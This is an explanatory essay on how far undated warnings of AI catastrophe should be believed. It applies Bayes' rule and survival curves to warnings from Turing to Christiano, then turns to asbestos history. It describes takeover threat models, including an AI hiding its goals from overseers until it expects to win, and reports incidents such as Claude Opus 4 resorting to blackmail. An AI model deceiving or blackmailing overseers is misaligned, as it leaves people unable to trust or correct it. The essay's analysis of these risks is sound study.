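# How to judge the credibility of undated warnings about advanced AI catastrophe

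## What an undated warning says and what it leaves out

An undated warning is a statement that some harm will or may happen, with no time by which it should have happened. People have issued such warnings about advanced artificial intelligence since the first years of electronic computing, saying that machines will escape human control or kill a great many people, possibly everyone. The credibility of a warning is how probable the harm is, given the warning and everything else known. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can see the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts it is fairly clear whether the forecaster is any good. An undated warning has no set day on which to check it, so readers have to look for other evidence, such as how similar warnings turned out or what AI systems have done so far.

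A complete warning would include the hazard, how it would come about, any conditions that must hold first, the size and probability of the harm, a date, and a recommended response. The best-known AI warnings each lack several of these, though not all lack the same ones.

### Five AI warnings, taken apart

The mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest undated warnings in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that if people could build thinking machines, the machines would soon outstrip human powers, and "at some stage" we would have to expect them to take control. He did not say what would happen to us afterwards.

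In another radio talk that May, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing was a little more specific. He said that the danger, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next millennium. This gives a wide window for the danger if it is real, but no probability that it is real. If people are still in charge in 2951, he will not have been wrong, because he allowed that the danger might never come.

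The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a famous one-sentence warning, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They named the hazard and the priority it should have, but the word "risk" did not commit them to a probability. A person who puts extinction at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign.

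The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* contains even less. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025, and it has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". (Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.) Strictly, the statement gives advice but no warning. The harms appear in a paragraph of context above it and range from economic obsolescence to extinction, so somebody worried only about jobs could sign too. That paragraph gives a date, "the coming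 decade", for when AI companies hope to build superintelligence, but no date for any harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much blunter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, quotes their thesis that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This is a conditional prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about what will happen if someone builds superintelligence this way, but they don't say in that sentence whether or when anyone will.

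A reader who wants an overall probability therefore has to estimate the chance that somebody builds such a machine and multiply it by the chance of death afterwards. The book's thesis is compatible with very different results. If death afterwards is near-certain, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence makes the overall risk about one in three, while a one-in-fifty chance makes it about 2%.

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 gives a date, unlike the others. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems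 pursuing their own goals would control Earth as humans do now, and that nobody who wanted to stop them could. By late 2029 everyone will know whether that has happened, but it will be much harder to settle whether the risk was "high", because events with a high risk of happening often don't happen.

| Warning | Harm and its size | Mechanism | Condition | Probability | Date | Advised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
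| Turing, 1951 (*A Heretical Theory*) | Machines take control; size not stated | Machines outthink people | Thinking machines exist | "Expect" | "At some stage" | None |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction | None | None | "Risk" | None | Make it a global priority |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 (statement without its context) | None | None | None | None | None | Prohibit until two conditions hold |
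| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 (thesis sentence) | Death of everyone | In the book, not the sentence | Superintelligence built by roughly current methods | "Will" | None | In the book, not the sentence |
| Christiano, 2026 (opening sentence) | AI takeover | None | None | "High" | Within three years | None |

Christiano does give numbers, though not in his most important sentence. Wells reports that when asked what counts as high, he found it hard to say, but told the same audience that the three-year risk is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and, in a footnote, put it at 4% over one year and 15% over three. On 16 November, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he called the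 risk of takeover over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. In the lectures, as quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026), he gave "maybe 20 percent" as the chance of a wider harm within a year, in which misaligned AI stops people from going about their normal lives because they are dead or enslaved or have suffered collateral damage.

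These figures need not contradict one another, because they cover different periods, harms, and assumptions about how fast developers go. But nobody could have worked them out from the words. Christiano wrote of "meaningful risk" in September and used the same phrase in November for the next six to twelve months, though his one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled in between (if the loose November figure is precise enough to compare). Press reports then spread the words and the numbers separately. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted the September sentence without its footnote. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, gave Forbes Australia's readers "high risk" and no percentage, and three days later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, led with the number. Someone could read a good deal about Christiano's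 warning and still not know whether he means one chance in twenty-five or one in two.

### Why authors leave out the date

Yudkowsky and Soares defend giving no date on their book's website, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. They argue that some predictions are "easy calls" and others are "hard calls", and that an end state can be easy to predict even when its timing is hard. Their example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions and in 1939 helped warn the US government about atomic weapons. He was right about the bomb, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

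They also give evidence that predicted dates for AI in particular are unreliable. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. These examples were all picked to show that AI can arrive sooner than people expect, but some predictions have been too early. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. No machine could do this by then, though chatbots can now. Turing was right about the ability but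 a couple of decades off on the date, which fits the easy-call argument rather well.

Szilard's example is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite him because the bomb worked, while people who were equally confident about some other end state, and were wrong, are harder to recall. More importantly, Szilard's predicament excuses him from naming a year but not from giving a range. "Probably within twenty years, if it works at all" would have been an honest, checkable answer in 1939. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to hold a similar view themselves. According to BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*, they would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than 20 years away. So the hard-call argument is a good reason to leave out an exact date, but not much of a reason to leave out a rough one. Christiano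 handles this well in his footnote, where he gives his two percentages and adds that they express his subjective beliefs, with no claim to a model that yields "precise or stable estimates".

The 2023 statement gives so little detail for a more social reason. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes from its preamble, which was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct text was meant to "open up discussion". Each added date or percentage would presumably have led some people not to sign.

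Sceptics have a less charitable explanation, which is that an author who gives no date can never be proved wrong. In a conversation about forecasting published by the Future of Life Institute, one speaker says that someone who gives every sports team a 50% chance will "never be terribly wrong" and never terribly right either. An undated warning is safer still for its author, because there is no set time at which to judge it. This reasoning leads easily to the charge that such warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them.

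### Possible, probable, worth acting on

Much of the disagreement over these warnings comes from failing to separate whether a harm is possible, how probable it is, and whether to do anything about it. Turing separated the first two in a radio talk. He said that pigs or rats might one day supersede us and called this "a theoretical possibility which is hardly controversial", but added that we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we don't worry about it. Showing that an AI catastrophe breaks no law of nature likewise establishes only that it is possible, and further evidence is needed to show that it is likely enough to worry about.

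A warning can be well worth heeding even if it has little credibility, because credibility concerns only how probable the harm is, and a low probability can be enough to justify action. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is not acceptable to him. A person can agree with him completely and still think the warnings 99% likely to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty", and in *Will there be warning shots?* they advise against waiting for a clearer alarm, since one may never come. This is sensible advice about how to act on a given probability, but it gives no reason to think the probability is higher. The Statement on Superintelligence also contains only advice. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended it, in a comment that Hardin quotes, he had to add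 the claim that the technology, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction".

### How evidence should change belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

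The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone collects 100 past warnings that resemble a new one and finds that 10 proved true. The collection is the reference class, and the share that proved true, 10%, is the base rate. Before any further evidence, the odds that the new warning is true are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Then an early sign of trouble appears, one that accompanies 60% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting the warnings gives the same answer, because the sign would accompany 6 of the 10 true warnings and 18 of the 90 false ones, so 6 of the 24 warnings with the sign would be true.

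The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. If only 1 warning in 100 had proved true, the same sign would raise the probability from 1% to about 3%. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from different starting probabilities. One reader compares the warnings to those scientists have given about new technologies, another compares them to predictions of the end of the world, and the two can look at identical evidence and still reach very different probabilities.

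Calculating the ratio also requires two probabilities. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the last few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad. That addresses the numerator, the probability of the evidence if the danger is real. A listener still has to estimate how probable the same things would be if AI were advancing fast and no takeover were coming. If they would be about as probable, the ratio is close to 1 and the listener's belief should stay where it was.

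A reader can multiply the odds by another likelihood ratio for each person who repeats a warning only if each person adds evidence or arguments the others did not. Most of the 71,000 people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence presumably drew on the same few arguments.

By the same test, a missing date should hardly change how credible anyone finds a warning. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a well-informed author will often leave the date out because timing is hard to predict. If the sceptics are right, an ill-informed author will also leave it out, to avoid being proved wrong. If both are right, the omission is about equally likely whether or not the author is well informed. It does, however, deprive readers of the evidence they would have had when the date arrived.

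The lack of a date also makes the base rate harder to obtain. To find one, somebody has to sort old warnings into those that proved true and false alarms, where the harm was not real. The true ones include missed warnings, on which nobody acted in time, and people who warn about AI most like to cite these. A dated warning can be sorted soon after its date passes, but Turing's 1951 warning gave no date and still has not been sorted.

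## What uneventful years do and do not show

Turing warned in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and seventy-five years later they have not. Sceptics often count quiet years like these against a warning. They are partly right, because each year gives a harm that is coming another chance to arrive. How far belief should fall depends on how likely the harm was to arrive in those years if the warning is true. A single quiet year can therefore nearly refute some warnings, even though fifty would barely weaken others.

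### How to calculate the effect

The hazard rate is the chance that the harm happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 5% a year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 95%, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Statisticians call the chance of reaching time t without the harm the survival probability, S(t).

So if the warning is true, the probability that nothing has happened by time t is S(t). If it is false, there is no harm to come and the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio for "it has not happened yet" is S(t) divided by 1, which is just S(t). A reader who began with a probability p that the warning is true should now give it the probability

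p × S(t) / (p × S(t) + 1 − p)

S(t) is never more than 1, so quiet years can lower belief or leave it alone but cannot raise it. Here is what they do to three imaginary warnings, for a reader who starts at 50%:

| Hazard if the warning is true | After 1 quiet year | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 49% | 46% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.1% a year until AI reaches some threshold of ability, which it has not yet reached | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% |
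| 90% every year | 9% | 0.1% | Under one in a billion | Practically zero |

Someone who claims a 90% chance of catastrophe each year has lost nearly all credibility after one quiet year. A claim of a steady 5% a year loses credibility slowly. A warning about what will happen once AI passes some threshold loses hardly any, and this is reasonable. If an engineer warns that a bridge will fall once heavy lorries use it, ten years of bicycles don't test the warning. Turing's warning was about thinking machines, so most of the seventy-five years since he gave it didn't test it either. Slow harms can also leave early years quiet, because the damage takes time to appear. Asbestos, for example, causes cancers decades after people breathe it in.

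The formula also shows in advance that three years with people still in charge would not refute either of Christiano's estimates. A reader evenly split between no risk and his figure of 15% over three years should lower their confidence in his figure only from 50% to 46%. A reader evenly split between no risk and the "coin flip" he gave for development at full speed should lower their confidence in the coin flip to 33%.

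A hazard of 5% a year is like rolling a twenty-sided die once a year and waiting for a 1. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* pointed out that the expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty after any number of failures, even just before the 1 comes up. So a person who has said for decades that some harm is about twenty years away may be consistent. But each uneventful year should make that person somewhat less credible to anyone who isn't sure the die has a 1 on it.

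### The doctor who was wrong three times

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends people who keep warning of a danger. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and again at 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that the doctor made no failed predictions, because saying that an inevitable event might happen now is different from predicting that it will.

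Alexander gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Some commentators had argued that people who feared escalation were wrong, because the United States sent one new weapon after another and Vladimir Putin did not start a world war. Alexander supposes that one theory gives a 2% chance of a tactical nuclear strike for each new weapon and a rival theory gives no chance. Someone who starts out evenly split between them should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability after three weapons and no strike. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.98 cubed is about 0.941 and 0.941/1.941 is about 48.5%.

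The calculation doesn't involve a rising dose, though. The chance is 2% every time, and the worrier keeps most of his credibility only because 2% is small and there were only three weapons. After a hundred weapons, his credibility would fall to 12%. Alexander offers two separate excuses for a repeated warning, that the stated hazard was low and that most of it lay ahead. Both keep S(t) close to 1, but a warner may be entitled to only one of them, or to neither.

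Alexander sees that his argument could excuse almost anybody, and he limits it with an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. They repeatedly win, and no dictatorship follows. A bigger dose makes poisoning more likely, but nothing similar makes dictatorship more likely with each election, so Alexander says that readers should start from a fixed chance per term and change it only on new evidence. They should lose trust in Penny slowly if she gave a 2% chance and quickly if she gave 98%.

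Alexander works through an example in which a reader puts the chance at 0.00001%, Penny puts it at 90%, and the reader thinks each of them equally likely to be right. The reader's estimate is then 45%, and Alexander says it should fall to 0.09% after three safe elections. This is also correct, because the reader's confidence in Penny's figure falls from 50% to about 0.1%, and 0.1% of 90% is 0.09%. His only error comes at the end, where he says that the odds between a 2% claim and its rival would be 49 to 51 after three elections. They would be 48.5 to 51.5, as in the Ukraine example, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

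All of this requires the warner to give a probability. If Penny had only said "there is a serious danger of dictatorship", her friends could insist that she meant 2% and her enemies that she meant 98%, and nobody could say how much trust she had lost. Most undated warnings about AI leave readers in this position. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to laugh at these warners for having warned before, but it doesn't show that they are right.

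### Whether the hazard has to rise

Alexander's defence of AI warnings depends on AI being like the drug and unlike the elections. He writes that at some level of technological advance "AI has to be powerful", and that the chance rises over time. The drug comparison makes this argument look stronger than it is, because the doctor knows that a deadly dose exists, while people dispute whether AI has an equivalent. Every substance is toxic at some dose, even water, so p = 1 in the formula for the drug, and the answer is 1 however many safe doses the patient takes.

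Alexander makes a fairly modest claim, that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists commit attacks. A person can agree with this and still doubt that AI will take over or kill everyone. The claim is enough to defend a California bill that would have required safety tests on the largest models, which was Alexander's purpose, but it isn't enough to make an extinction warning credible.

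A reader asked Scott Alexander how many safe doses it should take before someone who wrongly believes that a thing is inevitable admits it is not coming. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten with two hypotheses about Fidel Castro, that he is an ordinary mortal or that he has found the Fountain of Youth. If Castro reached 110, the relative probability of the two should barely change, since a few mortals live that long and immortality starts out extremely improbable. If he lived to 150, immortality would at some point have become the better explanation.

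Another commenter gave an example in which you are 99% sure that something will happen within the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After one quiet day, you should hardly change your mind. After 990 quiet days, you should be only about 50% sure that it will still happen in the remaining ten, because 99% of the possible days have passed. Meanwhile, the chance that it happens the next day has risen from 0.1% to about 5%. So a warner who grows more anxious as the quiet days pass and a sceptic who grows more doubtful can both be reasoning correctly, since the warner is judging the chance that it happens tomorrow and the sceptic is judging the chance that it ever happens.

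But the example depends on there being a last day, and AI warnings rarely have one. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that AI is an even harder case than the drug, because it isn't obvious whether to count time, computing power or training data, but said that once you pick one "the math is the same". It is, but the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some amount of computing power is dangerous, and that this amount is equally likely to be reached in any of the next ten tenfold increases. If nobody trains a larger model for ten years, the reader's estimate stays at 50%. If developers make three tenfold increases in a few years without disaster, the estimate falls to 41%, and the chance that the next increase is the dangerous one rises from 5% to 6%. If computing power is the right thing to count, a short period of rapid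 progress without disaster is a much harder test of the warning than the decades after Turing were.

The hazard might also fall. Another commenter suggested that many defenders with good AI could stop one attacker whose AI had ten times the computing power, provided the defenders had practised on weaker attackers first. Someone replied that a tenfold gap might be wider than the one between monkeys and humans, and that the defenders' AIs may be neither trustworthy nor on the same side. Neither had evidence that would settle the question. More capable AI would be more dangerous if nothing else changed, but defences will change too, so anyone who warns that the risk must keep rising is predicting the progress of both AI and defences.

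### Whether anything could count against the warning

One of Alexander's readers asked for a single prediction of AI danger that had turned out false. The critic who answered admitted to having no idea where to find one, and complained instead that warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas) were not falsifiable. The same warning cannot both have failed and be unfalsifiable, because its failure would show that it was falsifiable.

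Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded the AI company Mechanize and say that critics accuse their work of destroying the world, so they are hardly neutral. But their demand is fair. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have always explained afterwards that their views fitted the new facts. Barnett had made the same complaint in earlier comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that anyone whose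 model is good enough to support such confident claims about the end should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, gave an example of a claim that nobody could ever refute. *Karl Popper Summoning Demons*, a thread on a philosophy forum, quotes his claim that there is a sequence of Latin couplets that makes the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right way at a certain time and place. A successful recital would prove the claim, but no number of failed ones can disprove it, since the right one may be still to come. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a simpler example, "unicorns exist".

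A single catastrophe would prove the claim "AI will someday cause a catastrophe", but no number of years without one can refute it. The reverse is true of "AI will never cause a catastrophe". Popper did not conclude that irrefutable claims are false. In *Science as Falsification*, he explains that he wanted to separate science from pseudo-science, not to determine which theories are true, and he accepted that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth".

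He also suggested backing the irrefutable claim with a stronger one that can fail. Nobody alive can refute "everyone dies", but a woman of 151 would refute "everyone dies before 150". A rough range of dates would make an AI warning refutable in the same way. Even without dates, quiet years can count against a "someday" claim if its author says anything about how likely the catastrophe is in a given year. Suppose a warning implies a steady 5% chance each year, and we initially give the warning a 50% chance of being right. Fifty quiet years would lower that to about 7%, although strictly they would not refute it. The philosopher John Norton complains in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that people use falsifiability as an easy substitute for the "rich and complicated" ways in which evidence supports a theory. Dismissing those fifty years as uninformative because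 they refute nothing would be a good example.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence by roughly current methods, everyone will die. This is a conditional claim rather than a prediction that disaster will come "someday". It is falsifiable in principle, because it would be refuted if someone built such a machine and anyone survived. Nobody can run that test yet, and running it would be a mistake if they are right. It would be more accurate to criticize the claim as "untestable for now" than as "unfalsifiable". That is still a serious criticism, because readers have to judge the claim without the most direct evidence.

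Several people have replied that this is no reason to think the thesis false. One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the same forum, grants that the arguments are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but says this "does not mean they're wrong" and that much depends on a reader's starting probability. This seems right, but the probability of a theory that nobody can test yet still depends on the strength of the arguments for it, and long arguments about unprecedented machines seldom justify near-certainty.

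Yudkowsky himself answers the charge with a coin. Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, compares the belief that a coin always lands heads with the belief that it is fair. A single toss has an even chance of refuting the first belief and no chance of refuting the second, yet nobody should therefore assume that coins they find in the street always land heads. So a belief can be easy to refute without being any more likely. (A hundred tosses would test the fair coin quite severely, but nobody is going to build a hundred superintelligences and count.)

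### What each side takes as evidence

Barnett and colleagues partly contradict their own title. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts such plotting, it is testable and the evidence so far is against it, so they can't also say that it makes no predictions.

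Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. But they count friendly behaviour as very weak evidence against it, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. These positions can be consistent, but anyone who counts the incidents as evidence for the theory must accept that their absence would have counted heavily against it. Suppose the theory made such incidents 90% likely by 2025 and a more hopeful theory made them 60% likely. Seeing the incidents then multiplies the odds on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Seeing none would have multiplied the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Barnett and colleagues deny that the incidents favour the theory at all. They say that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human,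 so the incidents fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives.

Each side also has a parable about good behaviour. In Barnett and colleagues' parable, a co-worker brings home-made cookies to the office. This could be part of a plot to poison everybody, but it would be silly to believe that without specific evidence. In Yudkowsky's, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that every past investor who withdrew got back 144% after two years, and calls any doubt about the next investors "theory".

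Both parables use the same calculation. Poisoners and kind colleagues both bring cookies, and swindlers and honest managers both pay early investors, so the likelihood ratio in each story is about 1 and the starting probability barely changes. The cookies seem safe because hardly any co-workers are poisoners, while the investment seems dangerous because honest returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to achieve. Neither parable helps set the starting probability for an AI, which is what the two sides disagree about.

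Yudkowsky's spokesman is also something of a straw man. A reviewer of the essay looked for people who had argued in 2024 that AI will not kill everyone because it hasn't so far, and found nobody. Barnett and colleagues come fairly close to making this argument, but they argue from how AI systems behave, which is better evidence than our survival so far.

### The claim that no clear warning need come first

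Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe say we should not expect a clear sign before it happens. They mean quite different things by this, and only some of those meanings make a warning harder to test.

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced, is mainly about how people react. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works better because it makes leaving the room socially acceptable. He says AGI lacks a signal that gives people this kind of permission. That could be true however much evidence there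 is, so the claim makes AI warnings no harder to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares's "Lemoine effect" also concerns how people respond to alarms. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In *The Lemoine Effect*, they say that the most easily alarmed person always raises each alarm about AI too early, that others correctly dismiss it, and that it is then hard to raise again when the technology has improved. Society is in the position of Alexander's patient. This claim can be tested too, since a single alarm that people first dismissed and later took seriously would show that the effect is not a general rule.

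In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim about the machines. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", they write, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. They also doubt that weaker systems will give a clear sign, noting that primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Yudkowsky's Ponzi parable gives a more detailed story in five stages. At first, AI is too simple to think about wiping us out. In the second stage it talks openly about foolish plans to do so, and in the third it develops more coherent goals, but companies can still punish it for revealing them. In the fourth it is clever enough to hide its goals, and in the fifth it expects to win and acts.

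The fourth stage makes the warning harder to test, because a dangerous AI in that stage behaves just as a safe one would. Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Someone who believes we are in that stage can reasonably refuse to be reassured by it, but can't treat it as a sinister sign either. If a warner described every stage before the last in this way, no observation before the last stage could raise or lower the warning's credibility. Yudkowsky and Soares don't go that far, since they say there are already plenty of warning signs for those who know where to look. Yudkowsky's second stage would have been a good intermediate prediction, something a warning implies we should see before the catastrophe, but he published it after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already behaved this way, so the prediction could not fail.

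The computer scientist Oren Etzioni takes the opposite view, that certain "canaries" would collapse well before AGI arrived. His view is easier to test than Yudkowsky's, because the canaries might collapse, or AGI might arrive before any did. But someone replying in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the canaries are only reassuring if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested asking AI researchers what their own fire alarm would be, and what they are confident nobody will achieve in the next few years. Another wanted to ask how much notice the alarm would give. People who warn of catastrophe could answer the same questions, which would be much easier for them than naming a date for the catastrophe.

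### If nobody is left to notice

Yudkowsky's parable includes people who ask "Has it destroyed the world yet?" and extrapolate from many years of hearing "no". If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would survive to answer "yes". Some people conclude that uneventful years are no evidence about extinction risk. Whether the risk was high or low, anyone still able to ask the question will find that extinction hasn't happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1. On this view, the reader of the 5% warning should still be 50% confident in it after ten years, rather than 37%.

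The usual answer is the philosopher John Leslie's firing squad thought experiment. Fifty marksmen aim at a prisoner and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a reader could work out before the ten years began that people were less likely to survive them if the warning was true. This seems the better argument, and it leaves the survival formula unchanged. For AI, the choice between the two views often matters little. A takeover or a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, and if the danger lies mostly beyond a threshold that AI has not reached, S(t) is close to 1 on either view.

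The absence of witnesses to an extinction matters much more to anyone estimating a base rate. Only living people can compile a list of past warnings of human extinction, so no warning on the list will have come true so far, however dangerous the past was.

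## Asbestos and leaded petrol: warnings drawn from early cases of harm

Smaller disasters leave survivors who can judge whether a warning was right. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and American scientists began warning about lead in petrol in 1922. They did not say when most of the harm would come or how many people it would affect, but they were broadly right. For decades doubters replied that nobody had found the harm yet, which was often true but usually weak evidence against the warnings.

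### Asbestos: an inspector, a patient and fifty deaths

Asbestos is a fibrous, fireproof mineral that factories spun into yarn and wove into cloth. Mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane reported in 1898 that the particles had proved injurious, "as might have been expected", where they hung in the air "in any quantity". The same annual report listed asbestos work among four dusty trades in which doctors blamed lung injuries on the job.

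Deane knew of injured workers and had a rough idea of the mechanism, but she had no count of victims. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who appear to thrive on it, but that they are only "the survivors of their mates". She knew that convincing proof would need comparative death statistics, which she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect.

A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he had started as one of ten people in the carding room, where machines comb the fibres, and that the other nine had all died at about thirty. In 1906 Murray described the case to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He said he had only the man's word for the nine deaths. He also said he had heard that factories now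 took considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked whether the nine were dead.

In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and included designs for equipment to capture the dust. Officials largely ignored him. Experiments on rats in 1911 made Britain's Factory Department suspicious enough to press for better ventilation, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to do more. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed injurious conditions". An insurer can turn away a small, dusty trade on suspicion alone, so these refusals are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, but they show that the suspicion had spread well beyond a few inspectors.

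The first health study of asbestos workers came in 1930. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 of them, while his colleague Charles Price studied ways to control the dust. A quarter of the workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the trade to 66% among those with twenty years or more. These figures were probably too low, because Merewether saw only people who were still at work, and the sickest had left.

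Somebody could probably have done a smaller version of this study in 1906. X-ray machines had existed for about ten years, and Turner Brothers had run its asbestos factory in Rochdale since 1880, so a few workers might have had 26 years in the trade. The industry was tiny, but Merewether needed only 363 people. Looking for nine death certificates would have been a much easier first step.

### Why the early studies found nothing

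Asbestos diseases have a long latency, which is the delay between first breathing the dust and falling ill. Gee and Greenberg give roughly these figures:

| Disease | Exposure usually needed | Delay before it appears | Study that established the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Ten years or more | Often decades | Merewether and Price, 1930 |
| Lung cancer | Ten years or more | 20–25 years | Doll, 1955 |
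| Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen | Sometimes only months | About 40 years | Wagner and colleagues, 1960 |

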